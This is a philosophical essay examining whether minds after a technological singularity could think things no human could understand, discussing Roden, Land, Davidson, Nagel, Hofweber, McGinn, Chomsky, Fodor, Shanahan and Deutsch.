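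It also follows that disconnection need not be fast or come from AI. Roden compares it to a new species splitting off from an old one. The users of the wordless medium might drift away from everyone else over many lifetimes, while some of them kept a limited ability to talk to ordinary people. Genetic engineering, artificial life, copied minds or some process nobody has yet imagined might lead to the same result.

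Some writers, such as the philosopher Andy Clark, share Roden's starting point but reject his conclusion. Clark holds that people are natural-born cyborgs who have always built tools into their thinking. On this view, connecting brains to machines continues an old practice, and we should stop believing in any posthuman future. Roden draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. If language and tools made the human mind what it is, a sufficiently different set of tools could make it no longer human. His reply is a good one, since a long history of gradual change doesn't guarantee that every later stage will be recognizably human.

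### Why the results could be known only afterwards

Roden argues that nobody could work out in advance what a disconnection would bring, because its results would be diachronically emergent. A result is diachronically emergent if it comes from a process that takes time and nobody can infer it from the process's initial state. The only way to discover it is to let the process run. For example, nineteenth-century thinkers such as George Boole and Gottlob Frege worked on formal systems of logic. Modern programming languages build on their work, but no forecaster of the time could have predicted from such abstract work how computers would affect the world.

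This form of ignorance can end. After one disconnection, people might be able to predict others of the same type, and they might build interfaces with the new beings and study them. Roden thinks that posthuman life is unconceived, but he denies that it must be unthinkable.

The argument that a disconnection must remain unknown until it happens has a weak point. Roden says that the only sure proof that a technology can work is a working model, but people often have good evidence without sure proof. Physicists had worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could sustain itself before anyone built a reactor, so people can sometimes work out an unprecedented event in advance. Roden says only that it is "plausible to suppose" that disconnections are emergent. This seems more plausible for how posthumans would live and what they would care about than for whether some machine could maintain itself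 unaided. People could probably foresee such a machine, at least in outline.

### The posthuman impasse

If Roden is right about our ignorance, people who develop these technologies face an ethical problem. They might be helping to create posthumans, so they seem obliged to ask whether the results would be good, which Roden calls accounting. The alternative, discounting, is to consider only the effects on human beings and their modestly enhanced relatives. Discounting looks irresponsible because the neglected effects may be the largest. But accounting may be impossible, because we might be unable to understand posthuman lives well enough to judge them. Roden calls this double bind the posthuman impasse.

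More information alone would not resolve the difficulty. Vinge suggested that a mind with rich connections to others might have no lasting sense of self. Human ethics generally asks whether someone's life goes well, whether they suffer, and whether they can direct their own affairs. These questions do not clearly apply to a being that does not experience itself as having a life. In Stross's *Accelerando*, software agents trade with one another too fast for conscious beings to keep up, and they dismantle inhabited planets for more productive uses. Stross can make this dreadful for his readers, but people who met the real thing would have to judge it for themselves.

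In 2010, Roden compared the singularity to Immanuel Kant's thing-in-itself, the world as it is apart from any human way of experiencing it. Just as anything we can represent to ourselves is not the thing-in-itself, any future we can anticipate is not, in Vinge's picture, a post-singularity future. The comparison is illuminating, but it also shows a danger in claims of this form, which cannot be refuted because any future that someone foresees no longer counts as post-singularity. Roden later rejected the comparison because it requires a fixed human nature whose limits we could trace from the inside.

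One way out of the impasse would be to find a human essence, a set of properties that nobody could lose and still be human. We could then judge each kind of posthuman by which of these properties it lacked. If being a moral person were essential, for example, we would know that some posthumans were not moral persons, and could count that as a loss. Roden calls this the apophatic method, after the theologians who describe God only by saying what God is not. He rejects it because our best explanations of how species and societies arise do not rely on essences. Biologists can treat a species as a population with a history, whose members need not share any defining trait.

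Roden concludes that if people can evaluate posthumans only after some exist, and they have an interest in evaluating them, then they have an interest in producing posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves. In an earlier paper, he wrote that those who are already becoming "just a little posthuman" can judge the posthuman.

Roden considers an objection based on the precautionary principle, which in all its forms puts a heavier burden of proof on those who want to do something potentially disastrous than on those who oppose it. Some disconnections could be terrible for human beings, and nobody could show beforehand that a given one would turn out well, because by Roden's own account its character cannot be inferred in advance. According to this objection, it would therefore be wrong to try to bring one about.

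Roden replies that the strictest form of the principle is self-defeating. If it forbids every technology whose distant effects are uncertain, it forbids nearly every decision about technology, including a decision to give one up, which could also have disastrous effects. A reasonable version would require some evidence of harm before people hold back, but evidence about disconnection would not appear until the technology was about to produce posthumans. Roden concludes that precaution therefore requires people to get into a position to see the danger, and that this is compatible with trying to produce posthumans.

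The reply justifies going only far enough to recognize a technology that could cause a disconnection, which is less than it needs to justify. It is also unclear how evaluation after the event would meet the original duty, which was to assess posthuman outcomes so that people could bring about the good ones and avoid the bad ones. A later assessment can guide only later choices, if there are any. Roden's answer is therefore most convincing for slow and partial disconnections, like that of the people who think without words, because others could watch the first few and decide whether to follow, and least convincing for the sudden, irreversible kind that worried Vinge.

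By 2018, Roden had become less hopeful. He wrote that people cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman "without pre-empting our deliberation", because they could gain the relevant knowledge only by becoming posthuman. He also doubted that any ordinary political process could settle the matter, because becoming posthuman might change who has a right to a say in it.

### Land and runaway capital

The philosopher Nick Land had described a much darker version of the same break two decades earlier. According to RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), Land was teaching at the University of Warwick when he gave a talk called "Meltdown" at a conference in the spring of 1994, the year after Vinge's lecture. The talk reads more like cyberpunk fiction than philosophy. It draws chiefly on the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who had asked in 1972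 whether the revolutionary path might be to speed up the market rather than withdraw from it.

Land's *Meltdown* begins with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity". In Land's account, trade and technology have driven each other forward since the Renaissance, around 1500, and have broken one political order after another. Epoch Magazine explains the idea as economic and technical systems that amplify each other until capitalism behaves like a single inhuman circuit. This process can start without a superintelligent machine, and markets come to produce machine intelligence as it continues.

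Land's talk, best known for the sentence "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", describes an ordinary economic mechanism. To a firm, human work is a wage cost that technology can reduce. Machines first replaced muscle, then fitted workers into the rhythm of production lines, and then surrounded them with environments that respond to their smallest movements. At each stage the system needs less of what is distinctively human. Land concludes that capital keeps its human features only as "a symptom of underdevelopment", and that man is a "drag" on it.

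Land's version of the limit thesis concerns meaning. He argues that trade puts a price on everything, and so replaces the values by which people have made sense of their lives with a single scale. This process also destroys human concepts. When the engineer Eric Drexler called molecular machinery the greatest technological breakthrough in history, Land objected that the description was misleading, because neither reason nor history had the slightest chance of surviving it. This is more radical than Vinge's claim, because even saying that something enormous will happen in human history uses an idea that would not apply afterwards. In a passage quoted in e-flux, Land calls capitalism "vast beyond human anticipation".

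Land also reverses the usual direction of time, describing modernity as the disguise of an invasion from the future, as if what lies beyond the singularity were causing its own arrival. The *Editors' Introduction* (2015) to *Fanged Noumena*, a collection of Land's writings, describes something that has been piloting modernity from beyond the singularity. Taken literally, this is a claim about physics, and Land gives no evidence for it. A milder reading is that a self-reinforcing process can look, from the inside, as though its end point were pulling it along.

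Land's talk "Meltdown" declares the future beyond anticipation, but it also makes an exact forecast. It lists the thresholds of the process as 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. The first gap is 256 years, and each later gap is half the one before. If the halving continues, the remaining gaps (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) add up to one year, so infinitely many thresholds would have passed by 2012. The forecast failed, since humans survived that year. A reader can excuse the failure by treating the dates as a literary device, but then has no better reason to read the rest of the story as a prediction.

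The mechanism is more credible than the dates. Firms do replace labour with machines when it is profitable, and an economy might come to need people less and less. But people can understand this process. If capital one day ran without us, we could still explain that machines had become cheaper than wages. By Roden's definition, capital has also not yet left the human network. He observes that financial markets depend on people much as an animal depends on its vital organs. Elsewhere he rejects a view close to Land's, in which planetary technology is an autonomous monster that obeys impersonal principles of efficiency. D'Ancona nevertheless reports, in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, that technology billionaires and far-right thinkers have taken up Land's vision.

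### Must an intelligent agent give reasons?

The views described so far assume that an intelligent agent could be deeply alien, which a long tradition in philosophy denies. Daryl Wennemann, whom Roden discusses, follows Kant in holding that a true agent is a person, who answers to reasons and can reflect on the world as a member of a community with shared norms. Calling a belief mistaken or an action foolish means judging it by a standard that agents hold one another to. On this view, a thing outside every such community might be powerful, but it would not be right or wrong about anything, so it would be odd to call it intelligent.

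If this is correct, any posthuman mind would be social and would probably use language, whatever its body was like. People could in principle ask it for its reasons. They might find these hard to follow, as most people do advanced mathematics, but the strongest form of the limit thesis would be false of anything that counted as a mind. Land's runaway capital would then be closer to a mindless process, such as a storm, than to an alien intelligence.

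Roden calls this view bounded posthumanism and objects that it leaves one of its assumptions unexplained. Since nothing in bodily movements and noises themselves marks them as giving reasons, the most plausible account is that they count as a practice if a competent interpreter would judge them to be one. But the interpreter is also an agent, and the theory does not explain what makes an interpreter competent. The view also implies that almost no animal is an agent, which is hard to accept for wolves or octopuses.

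Roden's alternative requires much less. He defines an agent as a system that maintains itself, and it has more autonomy the better it can exploit the world to survive. His extreme case is the hyperplastic agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the power to make more. Suppose that mental states depend on physical states but nobody can deduce them from physical states. Such an agent could not work out before altering itself what it would believe or want afterwards. Concepts like belief and desire would be useless to it for planning its own changes, so it would have no reason to use them. Since people interpret one another using these concepts, we could not interpret the agent.

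A defender of the bounded view could answer that we often rely on links we cannot deduce. People knew that coffee kept them awake long before anyone knew why, and a hyperplastic agent might likewise learn from experience which changes led to which desires. Roden's argument works only if the changes are so fine and varied that no such regularities would last. He admits that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours, and he uses the example to loosen our assumptions, not to prove that such agents could exist.

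The two sides disagree partly about whether to use the word "intelligent" for a self-maintaining system. Such a system could compete with people for energy and land whatever we call it. But the word matters to the limit thesis, which is about the arrival of greater minds, not just more powerful self-maintaining systems such as storms. Roden accepts that the looser definition of an agent has a drawback. If some agents are so strange that we could not recognize them as agents, we cannot use the disconnection thesis to tell when a disconnection has taken place.

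## Can people describe a limit to their own thinking?

The strongest form of the limit thesis is that the future contains things no unaltered human mind could grasp. This claim seems to undermine itself, because anyone who asserts it appears to be talking, and therefore thinking, about those things.

Ludwig Wittgenstein met this difficulty in the preface to the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, his early book on logic and language. He says the book will draw a limit to thinking, then corrects himself, because drawing that limit would require thinking both sides of it, and so having to "think what cannot be thought" (Standard Ebooks edition). He instead draws the limit in language and concludes that whatever lies beyond it is "simply nonsense".

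Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* concludes that whatever lies beyond the limit of language is nonsense. That conclusion is about what anyone could express, whereas the limit thesis is about human beings and assumes that some other mind can think what we cannot. What lies beyond our limit might make perfect sense to that mind, so Wittgenstein's conclusion doesn't show that there is nothing beyond the limit Vinge describes. It is still hard for people to say where that limit is, because they are all on the same side of it.

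The philosopher Graham Priest thinks this problem recurs throughout philosophy. In *Wittgenstein and the Paradoxes at the Limits of Language* (2025), an interview on the Blog of the APA, he says there are thinkers in every tradition he knows who conclude that some things lie beyond language, but who have to talk about those things to argue for this. Marconi (1997), in a review of Priest's *Beyond the Limits of Thought*, gives Kant as an example. Kant held that we cannot conceive of things in themselves, but he made judgments about them and so did conceive of them.

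Priest finds one pattern of argument behind most of these cases. It needs a collection and a rule that takes any suitable part of the collection and produces an item outside that part but still in the collection. Applying the rule to the whole collection gives a contradiction, because the resulting item must be both inside and outside it. The ordinals, for example, are numbers for positions in a sequence (first, second, third, and on past infinity). After any unbroken run of ordinals from the beginning, there is a next one. The ordinal after the run of all ordinals must be in the run, because it is an ordinal, and cannot be in the run, because it comes after all of them. A limit on human thought seems to work the same way. When we describe something as outside everything people can think about, we are thinking about it.

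Priest accepts the contradiction. He holds that some contradictions are true, and that thought has limits that nobody can cross and that people do cross. Standard logic rules this out because it lets every statement follow from a contradiction, so Priest has to use a logic without that rule. Defending the limit thesis this way has a serious drawback, because if posthuman thoughts were both beyond us and within our reach, it would be hard to say what anyone should expect.

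### Stating a fact and talking about it

*Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (Hofweber 2018) offers a simpler answer by separating objects that nobody can describe from facts that nobody can state. An object about which nothing true can be said does seem paradoxical, because that would itself be a true thing to say about it. A fact that we cannot state does not raise this problem. Stating a fact means uttering a sentence with that fact as its content, and we can say true things about a fact without doing that, including that we cannot state it.

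Similarly, there are whole numbers that nobody has ever written out in digits, because there are infinitely many and people have written out only finitely many. We can be certain of this even though writing out such a number would stop it from being an example. Wittgenstein's requirement that we think both sides of a limit applies to someone who tries to show what lies beyond it, but not to someone who only argues that something does.

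### Davidson on minds that nobody could interpret

The claim that there are thoughts beyond ours might be consistent and still not mean anything definite. The philosopher Donald Davidson raised this objection in a lecture to the American Philosophical Association in December 1973. He was arguing against the idea that cultures, or scientists of different periods, see the world through conceptual schemes so unlike each other that nobody can translate between them. He noticed that defenders of this idea always explain the alien scheme in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, argued that Hopi and English cannot be matched with each other, but he used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean.

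The argument of Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, applied to a wholly alien mind, runs like this:

1. Two groups have different conceptual schemes only if they speak languages that cannot be translated into each other.
2. Speaking requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and we can hardly credit a being with such beliefs unless we can translate its words. If we could interpret none of its activity, we would have no evidence that the activity was speech or came from a mind of this kind.
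3. Someone might propose another test, by which a system of signs is a language if it organizes the world or fits the evidence, whether or not we can translate it.
4. To organize something is to arrange the things in it, as someone who organizes a closet arranges the shoes and shirts. A language that arranged the same things we talk about would be much like ours.
5. To fit all possible evidence is just to be true. So the alien scheme would have to be a set of sentences that are largely true but untranslatable.
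6. We do not understand what it is for sentences in a language to be true independently of translation.
7. So the idea of a language entirely beyond translation, and of a mind that thinks in it, makes no clear sense.

Davidson thought it would be too quick to stop at step 2, because that would make translatability part of the definition of a language. His argument therefore depends mostly on step 6, which he supports with a test devised by the logician Alfred Tarski. An adequate theory of truth for German, stated in English, has to imply sentences like "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half of that sentence translates the German, so the test relies on translation.

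This is a good argument against a mind we could not interpret at all. If a cloud of gas gave off complicated signals and nobody ever made sense of any of them, calling it a greater mind would be a guess. But Davidson says in passing that he will "neglect possible asymmetries", and the limit thesis is about an asymmetry. Vinge's superhumans could translate everything we say, but we could not do the same for them. A machine that discussed the weather and the electricity bill in fluent English, and was right about both, would give us plenty of evidence that it had a mind. If it then said that some of its other thoughts could not be expressed in English, step 2 would give us no reason to dismiss that claim.

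Davidson considers a similar case, in which we can translate Saturnian and speakers of Saturnian can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. Even if they told us so, he says, we would begin to wonder whether we had understood their language correctly. That doubt would be reasonable if our Saturnian were poor, but if our translations had worked for years on every other subject, the simplest explanation would be that the Saturnians meant what they seemed to mean.

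He also allows that we can make sense of local failures of translation when most translation succeeds, but he denies that such failures would show that others had concepts radically different from ours. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, we conclude that the friend uses the word differently, not that they have misjudged where the mast is. We interpret other people by assuming that they are mostly right, and when a sentence still sounds wrong, nothing forces us to attribute the difference to their concepts rather than their beliefs. So if a posthuman said something that seemed absurd, we might be unable to tell whether it had a concept we lacked, had made a mistake, or was using a word oddly. This makes the limit hard to locate, but it is no reason to think that the limit doesn't exist.

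### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), and *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reconstructs the dispute. Nagel rejects the claim that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. This is weaker than the claim that we can conceive of it now, since a person who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it but could learn to. Nagel regards even the weaker claim as a form of idealism, the doctrine that reality depends on minds, and calls it "crazily self-important" for creatures as small as we are.

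Thomas Nagel asks us to consider people with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old. Some truths, for instance in mathematics, hold even though these people could never understand them. Other beings might be as far above us as we are above these people, and might understand truths that we could never grasp.

The comparison with nine-year-olds is much better than Vinge's comparison with goldfish. Hanson objected that a goldfish has no general language and we do, but nine-year-olds have one too. We understand almost everything they say, so Davidson's doubts about uninterpretable minds do not arise. Their limit is not paradoxical either, since we can say what lies beyond it. If one of them wondered whether some truths were beyond all of them, the thought would be intelligible and correct.

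Edward objects that Nagel has only explained why his view is natural, which is like arguing against determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. Davidson knew he was rejecting the natural view and gave a reason based on Tarski, which Nagel never discusses. The example of the nine-year-olds suggests an answer. If they applied Tarski's test and refused to call any sentence true unless they could translate it into words they understood, they would reject a good deal of true mathematics. Translation may well be how a speaker checks which sentences of another language are true, but it does not follow that the speaker can understand every truth.

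Davidson could reply that everything adults know can be expressed in the children's language, even if the children cannot follow it. Edward gives an example. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and show how on the board. The child cannot follow, and tests show that the child will never be able to follow such explanations except in simple positions. The child already has every concept in the explanation (king, move, check) and knows that there was a forced mate, but cannot understand how it worked.

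Edward uses the case to defend Davidson against the charge of idealism. Davidson can hold that our language is able to express every truth and still admit that we could not understand some of the sentences. But then his argument does not refute the limit thesis. Even if posthumans could put all their knowledge into English, some of it could still be unthinkable for us.

### Hofweber's argument that there are no unstatable facts

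Hofweber first argues that if we accept the usual picture of facts, which he goes on to reject, we should expect there to be some facts that we can't represent. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and other creatures could likewise represent facts that we can't. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if the facts we can represent were all the facts there are.

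His argument depends on how we interpret sentences like "Sue said that it is raining". On the standard view, "that it is raining" refers to a proposition, and Sue stands in some relation to it. Propositions then exist whether or not anyone represents them, and there may be some that we cannot represent. On the rival view, which he calls internalism, the words specify what Sue said without referring to anything, much as "a unicorn" specifies what a child wants.

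Internalists have to explain why "Sue said that snow is white" implies "Sue said something", since "something" appears to refer to a thing that she said. But "My daughter wants a unicorn" implies "She wants something", even though there are no unicorns. In sentences like these, "something" lets us generalize from other sentences in our language without referring to an object. If "everything" works the same way when we talk about facts, then "We can state everything that is the case" means that we can state that snow is white, that two and two make four, and so on for every sentence in our language. Each of these claims is true, so on this view there are no facts that we cannot state.

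There are more real numbers than sentences in any human language, so it seems that for most real numbers, nobody could state the fact that the number is real. Hofweber responds to this problem by counting a fact as statable if we could state it once we were given a way to refer to the objects involved. The sentence "this is a real number" could then state the fact for any real number.

It follows that no alien could represent more facts than we can, although aliens might have better technology. Hofweber contrasts his view with that of someone who claims to own everything because "everything" means "everything of mine". That person has wrongly restricted the word, whereas Hofweber thinks he is describing how it ordinarily works when we talk about facts. He calls his view a kind of idealism because it makes the range of possible facts, but not what exists, depend on us. He sides with internalism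 but accepts that the dispute between the two pictures is largely an empirical question about language, which his paper does not settle. *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (Hofweber, 2023) develops the view at book length. In *Thomas Hofweber, Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, Eklund (2025) praises the book's originality and notes that much of it defends the strategy of arguing for idealism from language. In *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, Filcheva (2017) agrees that we should not describe the limits of human representation in terms of unstatable facts or truths.

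Anyone could use this argument. If Nagel's nine-year-olds say "We can state everything that is the case", then on this account their sentence sums up the sentences of their own language, so it is true even though they still lack the mathematics they were missing. Internalism may be the right account of the word "everything", but if it is, being able to state everything in this sense means much less than it sounds.

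Hofweber's question is also narrower than the one the limit thesis raises. He sets aside limits that would disappear if we had unlimited time and memory. For example, a list of the distances between all of Earth's roughly 10^24 grains of sand would have about 5 × 10^47 entries. Nobody could think through the whole list, but he does not count it as beyond us in principle, because each entry is easy to understand. The child's difficulty with chess might be of the same kind, if it comes from being unable to hold enough moves in mind. But a person with unlimited memory would no longer be an unaltered human being, so even if Hofweber is right, the limit thesis could still be true of people with human lifespans and brains.

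He also considers what follows if he is wrong. He imagines a world of whole numbers that can add, subtract and multiply. The result is always another whole number, so they never come across a half, although there are fractions between every two of them. Our ability to represent facts might be closed in the same way. If we can represent an event, we may also be able to represent its cause, so we never run into anything we cannot put into words. This would explain why no scientist has ever reported that the answer to a problem lies beyond human concepts. It also implies that our thinking could have a limit without our ever noticing it. We could state the possible answers to most questions we can ask about life after greater minds arrive, such as whether there will still be human beings, even if we had no idea which answers were correct.

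### Roden on radical aliens

Roden's objection concerns the phrase "no human mind". He uses "radical alien" for a being that humans could not understand even under ideal conditions. He argues that such a being could exist only if the inability to understand it were essential to being human. Because he rejects human essences, he concludes that there is no defined set of things that humans could never interpret, only things that particular people, with particular brains and tools, have not managed to interpret.

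Roden's argument would refute the claim that posthumans must be incomprehensible to every possible kind of human. Vinge's claim was narrower, since he always allowed that enhanced people might follow what was happening. A limit on people as they are now does not require a human essence. For example, no unaided human can run a mile in one minute, and the reason is how human bodies are built, not what it means to be human. Roden concedes that posthuman thinking could be so powerful or so strangely organized that no one could understand it without being altered to the same degree.

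### Restating the thesis

People often refer to knowledge that they do not have. A child who has heard of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes, can know that it is true, that a Russian mathematician proved it, and that he turned down a million-dollar prize for the proof. But the child could not explain what the conjecture means, work out what follows from it, or notice if an adult stated it wrongly.

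The same method works for minds greater than ours. Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, points out that if Alice is thinking about exactly one fact, we can stipulate that an invented sentence, "Xyzzies", means whatever fact she is thinking about. This would fail if a mind could only think certain facts in bundles, because we could not single one out. Pruss gives the example of God, who could not think a fact without also thinking everything that follows from it. Even then, we could refer to the whole bundle as whatever that mind was thinking at noon.

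So we can state the limit thesis without paradox as the claim that greater minds will know and act on some truths that no unaltered human could come to understand, however much those minds helped. "Some truths" refers to part of what those minds know, just as "Xyzzies" refers to Alice's fact. If Hofweber is right about how we generalize over facts, the claim has to be about understanding sentences rather than stating facts. The chess example shows that understanding a sentence and stating a fact are different.

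If an alien gave us a name for a truth, we could say "That is true", and in a thin sense we would have stated it. Hofweber considers this too easy and prefers a stricter test, on which a truth is beyond us if a creature that knew it and had mastered our language could not communicate it to us however hard it tried. He thinks names could fill many gaps in our vocabulary, so a truth that was beyond us in this sense would probably have a structure that our sentences lack. For example, a language that could only assign properties to objects could not say that one thing happened because another did. There might be other connecting words like "because" that human minds cannot use. Pruss notes that people extend their language by pointing at things as well as by defining new terms from old ones, so a fair test would have to allow demonstrations too.

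In this form the thesis is weaker than some of the claims Vinge and his readers made. The future would not be "completely unknowable", because people would know at least that certain truths existed and that someone was using them, and they might observe the results. No one could give an example of such a truth, since explaining it would show that it was not beyond us. The thesis also does not cover a mind that we could not interpret at all, because we would need to understand some of what a mind did before we had grounds for calling it greater than ours. It leaves open whether the truths beyond us would affect our lives, and whether they are a few curiosities or most of what there is to know.

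The restated thesis could also be consistent but false, if human beings, given enough time and good enough teachers, can understand anything that any mind can. Whether they can depends on what human minds are like, and philosophers disagree about that. Colin McGinn thinks our minds are built so that some questions are permanently closed to us, while others think human understanding has no such boundary.

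## Are there things no human being could understand?

Philosophers who answer yes usually start from biology. Human brains evolved because they helped people survive and raise children, so there is little reason to expect them to be good at everything. In 1989 Colin McGinn developed this idea into an argument about "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot grasp that property. Closure depends on the type of mind, so a property that is closed to rats may be open to monkeys, and it has no bearing on whether the property exists.

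### Closed minds

McGinn's example is the link between the brain and consciousness. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains why the brain produces conscious experience.
2. We could form a concept of that property by looking inward, by observing the brain, or by inferring it from what we observe.
3. Looking inward acquaints us with our experiences but not with our brains, so it cannot reveal the link between them.
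4. Our senses, and the instruments that extend them, present things that have shapes, sizes and positions in space. However closely we look at a brain, we will find only more things like these.
5. Inference adds unseen things to explain seen ones, on the model of what we have already observed. To explain what neurons do, we need only more physical properties, and we never have to bring in consciousness.
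6. So we cannot form a concept of the property that links the two.

McGinn did not think that the link was supernatural. It might be quite ordinary, and a different sort of mind might find it easy.

The argument depends heavily on step 5. McGinn imagined a mind that could form ideas only by copying what it perceived, and pointed out that it could never think of atoms. People have thought of atoms, and also of curved spacetime, which resembles nothing anyone has seen. McGinn needs a reason why this ability to go beyond the observed should stop just short of consciousness. His main evidence is that centuries of work have not produced an answer, but a problem that was merely difficult could also go unsolved for that long.

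Daniel Dennett raised another objection in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Animals that cannot understand electrons cannot understand questions about electrons either, so electrons do not puzzle them. People do understand the question of how brains produce experience, which suggests that they are not in the animals' position. But someone can understand a question and still be unable to follow the answer, as when a child who knows the rules of chess asks whether checkmate is unavoidable.

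Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people have some idea how to approach, from mysteries, which remain as obscure as when someone first raised them. He argued that our abilities and our limits have the same source. Children learn their first language quickly, from patchy evidence, because their minds consider only a few of the grammars that would fit what they hear. A child who took every possible grammar seriously would never settle on one. Chomsky suspected that scientists succeed in a similar way. Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, so scientists must have some inborn sense of which ones to try. If the true theory of a subject is not among the theories they are disposed to try, the subject is a mystery for human beings. Chomsky compared this to a rat that can learn many mazes but, however long it trains, cannot learn one where the correct path turns right at every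 prime-numbered fork (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on).

Chomsky's comparison between language and science is doubtful. Nearly every child masters a language within a few years without instruction, whereas science took thousands of years to develop and depended on writing, instruments and specialists who criticised one another's work. An inborn sense of plausibility may decide which theories occur to people first, but physicists gave up many plausible theories because experiments contradicted them. Chomsky's candidates for mysteries include how people freely choose what to say, but he offers no way to tell a mystery from a problem that nobody has solved yet.

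Jerry Fodor's version, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), assumes less. Any theory of the mind has to give it some built-in structure, and Fodor could not see how a mind could have such structure without some limit on what it could think. We already accept that every other species has such limits, since nobody thinks that spiders, for example, could work out the true physics.

Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) gives another argument for the same conclusion. Suppose people learn a concept by guessing what it covers and testing the guess. Someone who learns the word "bachelor" by guessing that it means an unmarried man must already have the concepts of man and marriage. Learning can therefore combine the concepts people have, but it cannot supply a basic concept, one that no combination would produce. If Fodor is right, every person is born with a fixed stock of basic concepts and cannot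 think any thought that requires another.

### One named limit

McGinn, Chomsky and Fodor give reasons to expect a limit, but say little about what a mind without it would be like. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan tries to describe such a mind in *Satori Before Singularity* (2012). He uses the label AI+ for a mind that nobody could produce just by making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. He asks whether we can say anything sensible about it, and suggests one feature of human thought that it might lack.

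Shanahan distinguishes several conditions, according to how a creature handles the difference between how things seem and how they are.

| Condition | What the creature can do | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reflective | It does not distinguish appearance from reality | Infants and many animals |
| Pre-reflective | It knows it can be wrong, so it can test its beliefs | Most people, most of the time |
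| Reflective | It wonders whether everything it perceives might be an illusion | Anyone whom Descartes's doubts have troubled |
| Post-reflective | It has been through those doubts and no longer sees a deep division between itself and the world | Perhaps a few people, and possibly an AI |

Someone who seriously wonders whether the world is an illusion seems to be left with one certainty, that they are thinking. This easily leads to picturing oneself as an inner subject, cut off from an outer world of objects. Philosophers then have to explain how the two are related. Some say the mind is just the brain, and others say it could not be. Shanahan sees little sign that either side is winning.

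McGinn blamed the same stalemate on a missing concept, writing in 1991 that we are "cut off by our very cognitive constitution" from the property that would explain consciousness. Shanahan also blames the human mind, but for an ingrained habit rather than a missing concept. He thinks we ask "What is consciousness?" as if it were like asking whether a tomato is a fruit, which biologists can settle with evidence and an agreed definition. No evidence would settle the question about consciousness, and changing the definition would not satisfy anyone, yet we remain convinced that there must be an answer.

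The post-reflective condition is what remains once this conviction has gone. Shanahan finds hints of it in Wittgenstein's later work and in Buddhism. In one early Buddhist text, an ascetic puts ten metaphysical questions to the Buddha, who declines to answer them and says he has given up taking positions. Shanahan thinks a person can reach this attitude only by a long struggle with the questions, though it can look like the attitude of someone who never thought about them. Such a person would differ from other people in practical ways. If doctors offered to copy your mind into a computer and destroy your body, you would want to know whether you would survive, but a post-reflective person would not think there was any further fact to know.

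More speed or memory would not bring this about, because a faster philosopher would only go back and forth between the same two answers more quickly. Shanahan traces the habit to our biology. Each human body has one life to protect, so evolution favoured brains that treat the self as precious and sharply bounded. An AI need not have that history. Shanahan borrows the philosopher John Campbell's idea of intelligent creatures that often split and merge, much like the merging minds in Vinge's 1993 talk, and adds that they would need quiet periods between these events because they could not think through a problem while constantly dividing. Such creatures could still do science and worry that everything was an illusion. But they would have little use for a lasting self, so they would more naturally conclude "there is thought" than Descartes's "I think".

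This is unusual in being an actual proposal about what could lie beyond us, but it fits the limit thesis awkwardly. Someone in the post-reflective condition has stopped wanting an answer, for reasons that readers of Shanahan's article can understand. They have not discovered a truth that the rest of us cannot follow. Shanahan also allows that a few people may have reached the condition after decades of mental training, although he finds the evidence thin. The condition is therefore a way of living with certain questions that is out of reach for most people, and it would not make any particular fact about the future unthinkable.

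Shanahan also claims that his sequence of conditions may be the only way a mind could become superior in kind to ours. He reasons that sophisticated thought may require many parallel processes working as a whole, and that any such whole would be able to suffer and would want to escape suffering. Each step is a guess, but if the guesses are right, a post-reflective AI might have no wish to improve itself or build successors, and an intelligence explosion could end at that stage. He grants that machines might become far more capable before reaching it.

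### Universal explainers

Fodor argued that a mind with built-in structure must have limits. But a small fixed structure can sometimes cover an unlimited range. Ten digits can write any whole number because the value of each digit depends on its place, whereas Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch uses cases like this to argue that human understanding has no limits.

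Deutsch's central comparison is with computers. Early calculating machines each did one job. A general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, although quantum computers do some things much faster. Deutsch thinks that people crossed a similar threshold when they became able to create explanations, by guessing at what lies behind appearances and criticising the guesses. He calls people universal explainers. In his view, a human being can in principle understand anything that any mind can explain.

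He also argues against the idea that part of the world is beyond explanation. If such a region existed and affected us, some events here would have causes that could not be explained, and we would be like people who attribute the weather to the moods of Zeus. If it did not affect us, it would make no difference. This is a good argument against a world that nobody could explain, but it does not refute McGinn's claim that somebody else could explain what we cannot.

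Towards the end of the book, Deutsch responds to Vinge by arguing that because people are already universal, there can be no superhuman mind as such, only minds with more speed and memory. People can acquire those too. He therefore accepts Vinge's weak superhumanity and rejects the strong form, and he would have to say that Shanahan's AI+ is impossible by definition. He ties intelligence to explanation. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked him in September 2025 about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain how. Deutsch agreed that it would count as generally intelligent.

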